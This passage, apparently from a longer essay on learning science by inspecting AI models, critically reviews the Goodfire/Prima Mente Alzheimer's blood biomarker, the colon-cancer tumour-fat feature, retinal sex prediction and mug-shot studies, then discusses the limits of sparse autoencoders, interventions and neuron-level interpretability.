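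Prima Mente couldn't tell which signals the classifier was using. This mattered because there were thousands of possible biomarkers, and Prima Mente had to decide which were worth testing in its laboratory, according to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a customer story on Goodfire's website.

### Tracing the prediction to fragment length

The team began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its location in the genome less accurately. The classifier doesn't need the embeddings to contain the location, because it already groups the fragments by region.

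To find out which information the classifier uses, the team also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, using a type that limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising activity. They then used gradient attribution to trace the classifier's predictions back to these features. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to dominate. Because length and methylation are related, the nine features may also carry some information about methylation, and correlation alone can't separate the two.

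Goodfire then examined how Pleiades represents length. The team projected the fragment embeddings into three dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of their variation as possible. The embeddings lay along a U-shaped curve, in order of fragment length. The curve had special points at several lengths, where its bending was unusually strong or weak, and these included 147 and 167 base pairs. (Goodfire describes 167 in one passage as a minimum of the curvature and in another as a peak.)

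Goodfire suggests that the model devotes extra capacity to these lengths, which may help a classifier. That could be right. The match with the size of a nucleosome is good evidence that Pleiades learned something real about DNA, but it is not evidence about Alzheimer's. Fragments of 167 base pairs are the most common, so a model trained to reconstruct cell-free DNA would be expected to represent them precisely even if they had nothing to do with the disease.

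### Eleven measurements in place of 7 billion parameters

The team then replaced the whole system with a model simple enough to read. They chose seven measures of fragment length, including the average, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. They calculated all seven in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person.

They then replaced each region's raw value with its rank among that person's regions. If three regions have average fragment lengths of 160, 166 and 171 base pairs, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If a processing delay shortened every fragment by 4 base pairs, the averages would fall to 156, 162 and 167, but the ranks would stay the same. Ranking removes any error that affects all regions equally. It also discards a person's overall fragment length, so the simple model can use only the differences between regions.

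To choose among the candidates, the team drew 100 bootstrap samples. Each sample was 81 random picks from the original 81 people, with repeats allowed, so it typically left out more than a third of them. Eleven measurements proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. This procedure filters out measurements that depend on a few unusual people, but it can't filter out a coincidence that runs through the whole group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people. With 2,478 candidates, some coincidences of this kind are likely.

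The final model is a logistic regression, which has the same form as a probe but takes the eleven ranks as input instead of activations. It estimates the probability that the person has Alzheimer's, and anyone can read its eleven weights. The share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core appeared especially often among the chosen measurements, which fits the idea that the disease produces unusually short fragments in certain regions. Some of the regions lie near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's, though Goodfire says nobody has established whether these regions control those genes.

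Goodfire calls this step distillation, which usually means training a small model to copy a large one's outputs. But this regression seems to have learned from the patients' diagnoses, with Pleiades influencing only the choice of what to measure. If the regression works, fragment lengths carry information about Alzheimer's, but Pleiades may not combine them in the same way. The evidence about what Pleiades does comes mainly from the nine features.

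### Results on 25 new people

The team tested the regression on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the original group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They scored it by AUROC, which compares every patient with every control:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the patient gets the higher score}}{\text{all patient–control pairs}}$$

A tie counts as half a correct pair. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly.

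| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier, tested on Parkinson's | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

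The interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For fragment length it stays above 0.5, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. But 25 people are too few to tell whether the test is nearly useless, with an AUROC closer to 0.56, or excellent, with one closer to 0.95.

Goodfire also says that fragment length generalises better than the kinds of biomarker already in the literature, but the evidence for this is weaker. The true value for methylation could be as high as 0.79, slightly above the estimate for fragment length. If we treat the two results as independent, the gap of 0.23 is only about 1.4 standard errors. All the classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer. Goodfire also built its own versions of the methylation and cell-type classifiers, using the same pipeline, and a published methylation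 test might do better. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 amounts to about nine pairs out of 156, which is far too small to interpret.

The Parkinson's result has a much narrower interval, which suggests a larger group of people. The result makes it unlikely that the classifier detects a strong general sign of neurodegeneration, and Goodfire thinks it indicates that the test could help tell the two diseases apart. However, a classifier that had picked up a quirk of the two Alzheimer's cohorts would also fail on Parkinson's patients.

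### Is it a new class of biomarker?

Researchers had already studied fragment length as a biomarker for cancer. They call the study of fragment patterns fragmentomics, a term Liu and colleagues trace to a 2012 patent on shorter fragments in cancer patients. In 2019 Cristiano and colleagues compared fragment lengths region by region across the genome to detect several kinds of cancer. Goodfire cites that work and claims novelty only for Alzheimer's, which it says earlier research had linked to methylation but not to fragment length.

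Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 exploratory study in which Santamaria and colleagues compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy older people. The two groups had similar amounts of cell-free DNA, but the patients had less of it at two of the usual fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Heuer, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 192 samples from two cohorts and found shorter fragments in patients with ALS, another neurodegenerative disease, than in healthy people.

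A larger study, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, reports that fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 older people. Its archive entry is undated, so it is unclear whether it came before Goodfire's work.

The phrase "novel class" in Goodfire's title is an exaggeration. Goodfire's more careful statement, that nobody had systematically applied fragmentomics to Alzheimer's, is much closer to the truth. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (2026) still calls this kind of analysis largely unexplored outside cancer, so "little-studied" would be a fair description. The eleven specific measurements do seem to be new.

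*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025) compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment sizes of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference easily explained by chance. This is evidence against patients' fragments being much shorter overall. It probably doesn't contradict Goodfire's regression, which uses differences between regions rather than overall length. A single median can't reveal those differences.

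### Blood tubes, meals and other diseases

Fragment length is hard to measure reliably. Liu and colleagues warn that the type of blood tube, the delay before processing, and freezing and thawing can all affect cell-free DNA. Eating also raises the share of short fragments in the blood half an hour later, though the change has reversed by two hours after the meal. If the patients in a study gave blood after lunch and the controls gave it before breakfast, a classifier could separate the two groups well without detecting anything about Alzheimer's.

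Ranking the regions gives only partial protection. When blood sits too long in a common type of tube, white blood cells release their DNA into the sample. This would affect some regions more than others, depending on how the cells package their DNA, so it could change the ranks. Goodfire found that regions associated with immune cells contributed to the final classifier and took this as a sign that the disease alters DNA from those cells. That may be right, but differences in how samples were handled could produce a similar pattern.

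Other illnesses could also mislead the classifier. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) found that fragment lengths differ after a stroke. Blood vessel damage is common in older people with dementia.

The OPTIMA result is the best answer to these worries. An artefact could explain it only if the same artefact separated patients from controls in both cohorts and in the same direction. That is less likely than an artefact in one cohort, but still possible because both cohorts come from Oxford (OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing). Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability reveals what drives a model's predictions but not whether those signals come from biology or from how people collected the data. Posner and colleagues raise the same objection to inferring mechanisms from models in general.

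### Interpretability as a way to rank hypotheses

Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", which is a more modest and defensible claim than discovering a biomarker. A hypothesis is worth testing if it is more promising than the alternatives, even if it turns out to be false.

Inspecting a model's internals can be useful even if the resulting readings are often wrong. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments at a time, and 1 in 100 of its candidate biomarkers is real. If it chooses candidates at random, it should expect one success in every five rounds of 20. If inspecting a model helps it choose candidates of which 1 in 10 is real, it should expect two successes per round, though the other 18 experiments would still fail.

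It is less clear how much the inspection helped in this case. Once somebody thinks of fragment length, they can calculate it from the sequencing data without Pleiades and find the 147 and 167 thresholds in earlier work on nucleosomes. A team with no foundation model could have tried methylation, cell types and fragment length in turn, as Goodfire eventually did, and reached the same results. The study of 645 people apparently found a signal in fragment patterns without inspecting a model.

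This resembles Davis's objection to the knot theorem, and the same answer partly applies. The team says it expected methylation to matter most, and that inspecting the model changed its priorities. That is a real contribution, although a smaller one than finding a signal no one would have thought to measure. Pleiades was also less likely to reveal something stranger, because the team had already limited the data to regions chosen for their methylation and then built its measurements from a quantity biologists knew well.

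We can't tell from one success how often this kind of triage works without knowing how many other models Goodfire has inspected and how many of the resulting hypotheses failed. Failed projects seldom become customer stories. Goodfire also sells interpretability services, and this customer story ends by inviting prospective partners to get in touch. Prima Mente has an interest in a successful blood test. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the companies published intervals that show how uncertain they are, but it is a good reason to wait for someone else to repeat the result.

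### Waiting for the larger study

In January 2026 the companies said that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and Goodfire promised to publish details. Neither company appears to have published those results by early December. The abstract of a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions work on cell-free DNA but not the Alzheimer's finding. Few outsiders have commented on the finding. A GEN article repeats the phrase "novel class of biomarkers" and quotes only Prima Mente's co-founder, Hannah Madan.

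GEN also reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. The study could provide much better data, but a good result for the full model would not confirm the eleven measurements, because the full model can also use methylation and anything else it learned. A direct test would require fixing the eleven measurements and their weights in advance, then applying them to several hundred people from other hospitals whose blood was all drawn and stored under the same rules.

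Even a successful test might not change how doctors diagnose the disease. NIH's *New Alzheimer’s blood test may tell when symptoms are around the corner* (2026) says that existing blood tests already give reliable diagnoses. A test with an AUROC of 0.78 might catch 70% of patients while wrongly flagging 30% of healthy people. At those rates, among 1,000 older people, 100 of whom have Alzheimer's, it would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 270. Fragment length would therefore be more useful as an addition to the existing protein tests than as a replacement for them, but the published results for the eleven measurements don't compare these two uses.

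## Image features that doctors learned from a model

Software calculates the eleven fragment measurements, so people can use them without learning to see anything. In some other medical studies, people had the harder task of learning a pattern from a model and then using it unaided, as the four grandmasters had to. Images suit such experiments because people can often see a pattern before they can name it.

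### A warning sign in colon tumours

After surgeons remove a colon tumour, pathologists examine thin stained slices of it under a microscope to help doctors choose the treatment. In stage II, when the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, chemotherapy helps only a small share of patients, and doctors find it hard to predict which ones.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from these slides. Most of the team worked at Google, and the slides came from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer in Graz, Austria. The network turns small patches of a patient's tumour into lists of numbers, averages the lists and converts the average into a risk score $f$. Nobody told it which patches mattered. Training made this product as large as possible:

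$$\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{deaths}}\frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{still followed at that time}}e^{f(X_j)}}$$

where $X_i$ is patient $i$'s set of slides. Suppose the hospital is following three patients with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and one dies. The death contributes a factor of 0.58 if the patient with the score of 1 died and 0.21 if one of the others did. The network therefore learns to give high scores to people who die early.

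The scores predicted five-year survival with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients. Nine known features, including tumour depth and spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the network was relying mostly on something else. According to *Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023), common interpretability techniques did not clearly show what it was.

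The team then used another network to turn 100,000 tumour patches into embeddings. This network had been trained to detect whether ordinary photographs look alike, but had never been trained on tissue. A clustering program used the embeddings to sort the patches into 200 groups by appearance. The survival model scored the patches in each group.

One group of patches had an average score of 2.76, and the next highest group had 0.97. Patches in which the tumour had invaded lymph or blood vessels, a known bad sign, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who knew neither the scores nor the patients' outcomes described the top group as small clusters of abnormal tumour cells mixed with a lot of fat. The team named this pattern the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. The amount of TAF in a patient's tumour predicted survival almost as well as the whole network, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.68 for the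 network.

TAF predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. This suggests that it was not only a sign that the tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, into the plentiful fat outside.

The embeddings came from the similarity network, and the survival model contributed only scores. Nobody read the survival model's activations, so this is closer to querying than to microscope AI. The team may not have needed the survival model, because they knew how much of each patient's tumour fell into each of the 200 groups and could have compared those amounts with survival directly. However, the model made the search easier because it could score more than 2.5 million individual patches, whereas survival is known only for whole patients.

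### Two pathologists and 258 patients

Wulczyn and colleagues first checked whether people could recognise TAF. Five members of the team studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then labelled 200 new ones. Their labels matched the clustering program's on 87.0 to 95.5% of the new patches. The two pathologists did no better than the three people without pathology training.

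*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, harder test, in which two pathologists scored TAF in 258 consecutive patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. The pathologists had 8 and 12 years of experience with gut tumours. After training on the published patches, they examined glass slides under ordinary microscopes without knowing the patients' outcomes. They classed TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

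Working separately, they chose the same class for 72% of patients. They agreed on whether TAF was widespread for 90%, but since most patients did not have widespread TAF, two people who guessed would also agree often. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.69 implies that the pathologists would have agreed on about 68% of patients by chance, and that they achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over chance. L'Imperio and colleagues note that pathologists have reached kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of lymph and blood vessels on the same kind of slide, although they have looked for it for decades.

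After settling their disagreements, the pathologists found TAF in 120 patients, widespread in 63 of them. The next table gives hazard ratios adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% intervals. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, patients in the first group were dying at twice the rate of those in the comparison group.

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
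| Several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| One place, against none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places, against none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The first row was the team's preplanned main analysis, and its result for cancer deaths could be due to chance. All of the visible effect comes from widespread TAF. Of the 63 patients who had it, 16 died of their cancer, compared with 20 of the other 195. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, and Google paid for part of the work. Still, two people learned a pattern from a computer's examples, and their judgments predicted survival in another country. That is better evidence of useful transfer than the grandmasters' scores, which measured agreement with AlphaZero.

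### Pathologists had found it too

In the same year that Wulczyn and colleagues published TAF, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described almost the same feature from their own experience with a microscope. They called it SARIFA (Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas). A tumour has it if at least one tumour gland or five tumour cells at its advancing edge touch fat cells directly. So TAF was probably new to most pathologists in 2021, but finding it did not require a model.

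Members of both groups later compared the two features in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). They reviewed 175 published TAF patches. The 25 most typical patches all showed direct contact between tumour and fat, but only 67% of the full set did. In the others, a strip of tissue or mucus often separated the tumour from the fat. A few contained inflamed tissue or clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer.

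They also examined 138 tumours with no direct contact between tumour cells and fat, 45 of which had TAF. Survival was not significantly shorter for those 45 patients than for the rest, but the group was too small to rule out a difference. The dangerous sign may therefore be tumour cells touching fat, rather than just being close to it.

This example shows how human guesses can enter when people name a pattern. Wulczyn's pathologists didn't know the outcomes, so they couldn't favour descriptions that fitted them. But they filled in a form with questions about tumour, fat, connective tissue and immune cells, so their descriptions were likely to use those terms. They also described what the patches visibly had in common, and the survival model may have been responding to only part of that. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which found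 a similar cluster of fat and inflamed tissue, warns that a cluster may have no precise definition that fits every patch.

The evidence for the human-scored version is now much stronger. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven groups with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55 to 2.01). Agreement in scoring (kappa) ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. All the studies looked back at old cases, and nobody has yet shown that using the feature to choose treatments helps patients.

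Other networks seem to have learned the same sign. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) covers more than 4,000 patients and reports that tumours that networks rate as high-risk are more likely to touch fat. High scores are also associated with known warning signs, such as tumour budding, in which small clumps of cells break away from the tumour's edge. Neither TAF study could adjust for budding, but several SARIFA studies did, and contact with fat still predicted worse survival.

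### Telling men's eyes from women's

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which eye doctors can't do despite seeing thousands of these photographs. The best-known network was trained on nearly 1.8 million images and reached an AUROC of 0.97. Predicting sex this way has little medical use, since doctors can ask the patient, but it makes a clean experiment because the right answer is always known and doctors start out unable to do it.

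Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a much weaker network to predict sex, using about 3,300 images of healthy eyes. Its AUROC was 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from another. The researchers made heat maps, a form of attribution that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. The maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A heat map can show that the vessels matter, but not whether male vessels are thicker, longer or a different colour.

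To find out which visual features mattered, the researchers kept the network fixed and repeatedly adjusted a photograph to raise the output for "male" or "female". As the images became more "male", they gained thick tubes that looked like extra vessels, and the edge of the optic disc became sharper. In the "female" versions, the disc faded.

The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, then tested them on images of real eyes that the network had not been trained on. Nine held up in a set of 100 images, and five in a second set of 400. Men's vessels had more junctions and branches and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

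Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that the step from pictures to hypotheses is subjective, and compare it to a scientist's first observations of nature. The comparison is fair, because later tests rejected nine of their 14 hypotheses. The remaining five are evidence about eyes, but they don't establish that the network uses those features. Researchers might also have found some of them without the network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that used known clinical measurements, including colour around the optic disc, to identify the sex of young adults with an AUROC of 0.78.

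### What 15 minutes of training taught

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images took part in the teaching experiment. In each trial they saw images of a man's and a woman's retina side by side and were asked to pick the man's. The training took about 15 minutes. It began with a short presentation on the differences, then moved to 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown each time.

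| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved by about 14 percentage points, far more than luck would explain. The doctors' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex. That job was thought to need long experience, but beginners did as well as professionals once they were shown a simple cue.

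Picking the man's eye from a pair is exactly what AUROC measures, so the trainees' 66% can stand beside the network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed everything the network had to offer. A rough calculation makes this doubtful. If a measurement is higher in men by $d$ standard deviations and has the usual bell-shaped spread, choosing the eye with the higher value is right with probability

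$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the set of 400 images, the largest of the five differences had $d=0.30$, which gives 58%. Someone who judged all five perfectly would reach about 65% if they were independent of one another. They aren't, since vessels with more junctions also have more branches, so the real limit is probably lower.

The trainees did slightly better than that. Perhaps the photographs in the experiment showed larger differences than those 400, or perhaps the trainees picked up other cues from the practice pairs, which anyone could prepare without a network. A group that received only the practice pairs would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but every participant got both parts of the training.

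The same group has since studied a question with more medical value, how diabetic eye damage differs between men and women. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained networks on 2,967 images from patients with the disease, with the men and women matched for age, ethnicity and severity. According to the University of British Columbia, the areas the model emphasised suggest that women may be more prone to swelling at the centre of the retina and men to a more severe form of the disease. This is still a hypothesis, and a follow-up study is under way. For healthy eyes, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the best networks' predictions as elusive.

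### Altering faces to show what changed a prediction

When researchers adjust a photograph's pixels directly, the easiest way to change a network's prediction is often to add a faint speckle that means nothing to a person. Even with precautions against this, Delavari's altered retina images had strange tubes in them. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) avoided this problem by using a generative network, which produces realistic images.

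The study examined how judges decide whom to jail before trial. A network that saw only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who guessed the decisions from the same photographs did significantly worse.

Let $G(z)$ be the face that a generative network makes from a list of numbers $z$, and let $m$ be the predicted chance of jail. The basic method repeats one small step many times:

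$$z\;\leftarrow\;z+\epsilon\,\nabla_z\,m\big(G(z)\big)$$

The gradient gives the change in $z$ that raises the prediction fastest, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. Because the generative network makes every image, the result should still look like a face. Carter and Nielsen's bolding direction changed letters in much the same way, but Carter and Nielsen had to start from fonts that people had already labelled as bold. This method doesn't need labels, so it can show a concept that nobody has named.

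Ludwig and Mullainathan showed people the altered faces and asked what differed. More than 30% of participants identified the change as "well groomed", according to Bocconi University. Another answer was "heavy-faced". In real mug shots, both features were related to judges' decisions even after the researchers controlled for demographics and facial features that psychologists had already studied.

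Having strangers name the features is better than having the researchers interpret the pictures themselves, as they did in the retinal study. But the method changes everything that raises the prediction at the same time, and the generative network may add changes that tend to accompany them in photographs. Someone who sees neater hair, clearer skin and a calmer expression has to choose one word for all of them. Checking the labels against real decisions would reveal a label that predicts nothing, but not one that predicts decisions only because it correlates with what influenced the judge. For example, defendants who look tidy at arrest might be more likely to have a home and a job, which a judge could learn from the case file.

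Ludwig and Mullainathan also say that neither ordinary people nor experts knew of these features, even tacitly. That is easy to believe for "heavy-faced" but harder for "well groomed", since defence lawyers often tell clients to tidy themselves up before they see a judge.

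## How a reading of the internals can be wrong

In the mug-shot study, people looked at altered faces and described the change as "well groomed". The conclusion that grooming sways judges could be wrong for three reasons. The altered faces may misrepresent what the network responds to. The network may respond to something that had no influence on the judges. And "well groomed" may be a poor name for the change people saw. Readings of other models can fail in the same ways.

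### What sparse autoencoders leave out

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hoped that an explanation could match the model completely. He pictured interpretability as turning a compiled program back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but people could understand it.

SAEs fall well short of that. The river network's SAE reconstructed the autumn activations slightly wrongly because the simpler description had a lower loss, and large SAEs also give up some accuracy for simplicity. Researchers measure the effect by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and checking how much worse it predicts the next token. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time would usually leave a language model no better than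 one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Bushnaq thinks the usual way of reporting these errors hides how large they are. A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on a chart as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes training that took far more compute, because the model gets from 5.0 to 4.5 early in training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that converting loss into compute is hard to do well, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE.

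Newer SAEs may lose less, but for discovery, what they lose matters more than how much. Leaving out knowledge that a model needs for only one protein family in ten thousand adds very little to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make the SAE keep it. An insight that no human has had could easily be knowledge of this kind.

### Features that depend on the seed

Training an SAE starts from random numbers generated from a "seed". If the features were simply in the model, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired the most similar features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs that cap the number of active features, as Goodfire's did for the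 blood-DNA model, varied more from seed to seed than those that penalise activity.

A feature that appears with only one seed may still be real, since each SAE has room for only some of what the model represents. Two SAEs can also divide the same representations into different features and both be accurate. But anyone planning a year of laboratory work on an unnamed protein feature should first check that it reappears when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds as an SAE failure mode, along with duplicate features and features that are never active.

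In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model then described the features, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted when each feature would be active. The scores were similar to those for trained models, probably because even a random network receives real English. If its activations differ between "river" and other words, an SAE can find a "river" feature that reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

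A feature with a sensible description is not, by itself, evidence of knowledge in the model. Simon and Zou guarded against this with a shuffled-weights control, but many reports of readable features have no such check.

### Worse than probes, but perhaps for a different job

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a language model. They compared ordinary linear probes on the activations with probes that could use only a few SAE features, and tested both on kinds of request that were missing from the training data.

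The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider retreat from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where the team can measure progress.

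In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied that the negative results concern detecting concepts that are already known, and argued that SAEs are useful for finding unknown ones. A probe is the obvious tool for detecting a known concept such as harmful intent, because people can label examples of it, but someone who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to label.

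Their evidence includes HypotheSAEs, a method that most of the same researchers presented in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of many texts, such as news headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people clicked on each headline.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature in a sentence, which becomes a hypothesis about what drives the outcome.

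On real data sets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the alternatives and needed far less compute than recent methods that ask language models for hypotheses. It also found new patterns in two subjects that researchers had already studied closely: how Democrats' and Republicans' speeches in Congress differ, and what makes online headlines appealing.

This is good support for SAEs as a source of candidates. But a language model could state each discovery in one sentence, so the discoveries were probably missing from the literature without being beyond human understanding. The reply also doesn't address one of Google DeepMind's results. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, those probes also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent,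 and it could equally discard information about something nobody has named.

### What an intervention can test

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output, as Simon and Zou did when they turned up the collagen features in ESM-2. An intervention can show that the model uses a piece of information.

Switching off a unit can show that the network uses its information, but not that we have labeled that information correctly. In the river network, switching off the second unit on the autumn day lowers the forecast from 8 to 6, so the network certainly uses that unit, but this doesn't show that it takes the season into account. The unit tracks how far rain exceeds snowmelt. Rain often exceeds snowmelt in autumn, so the season probe can use the unit to predict the season even though the network doesn't represent it. On a summer day with rainfall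 3 and no snowmelt, the activations are $(2,3)$, and the probe gives "autumn" a probability of 0.82.

Interventions can also push a model into states that no input would produce. Switching off the first unit on the same summer day gives activations of $(0,3)$ and a forecast of 3. Snowmelt can't be negative, so the first unit can never be more than 1 below the second. No weather produces $(0,3)$, and we therefore learn very little from the forecast of 3 about how the network handles real days. Large models have many more such states, and it is much harder to work out which ones they are.

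If removing part of a model barely changes its output, that result is also ambiguous. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one layer of a language model was removed, a later layer often made up for the loss. A researcher who looked only at the output might wrongly conclude that the removed layer had done nothing.

### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who coined the name "microscope AI" and now works at Goodfire, argued that this impression was largely a misunderstanding. If he is right, people can study the model's neurons directly, without a second network that loses information.

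In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to the image-recognition network on which he and Olah had based much of the original case. One famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so it seemed to combine two unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had made sense, but 99 to 100% did after he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same.

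He also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Poles that seem to mix several jobs often grew out of a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

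The cat-and-car neuron is encouraging for microscope AI because what looked like a mix of unrelated things was a single visual concept without a common name. It is also a warning, because people can invent a connection between almost any two things once they know they need one, so a plausible explanation of a neuron counts for little until it predicts something.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper published in November, put descriptions of this kind to the test. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which another model used to predict the neurons' behaviour:

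- It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Its token-by-token simulation of a neuron, limited to strong activations, recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after researchers removed the neuron.
- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since even a description as loose as "something about Colorado" would separate most such passages from random text. The third is the most impressive, because an explanation invented after the fact would be unlikely to lead to a new record.

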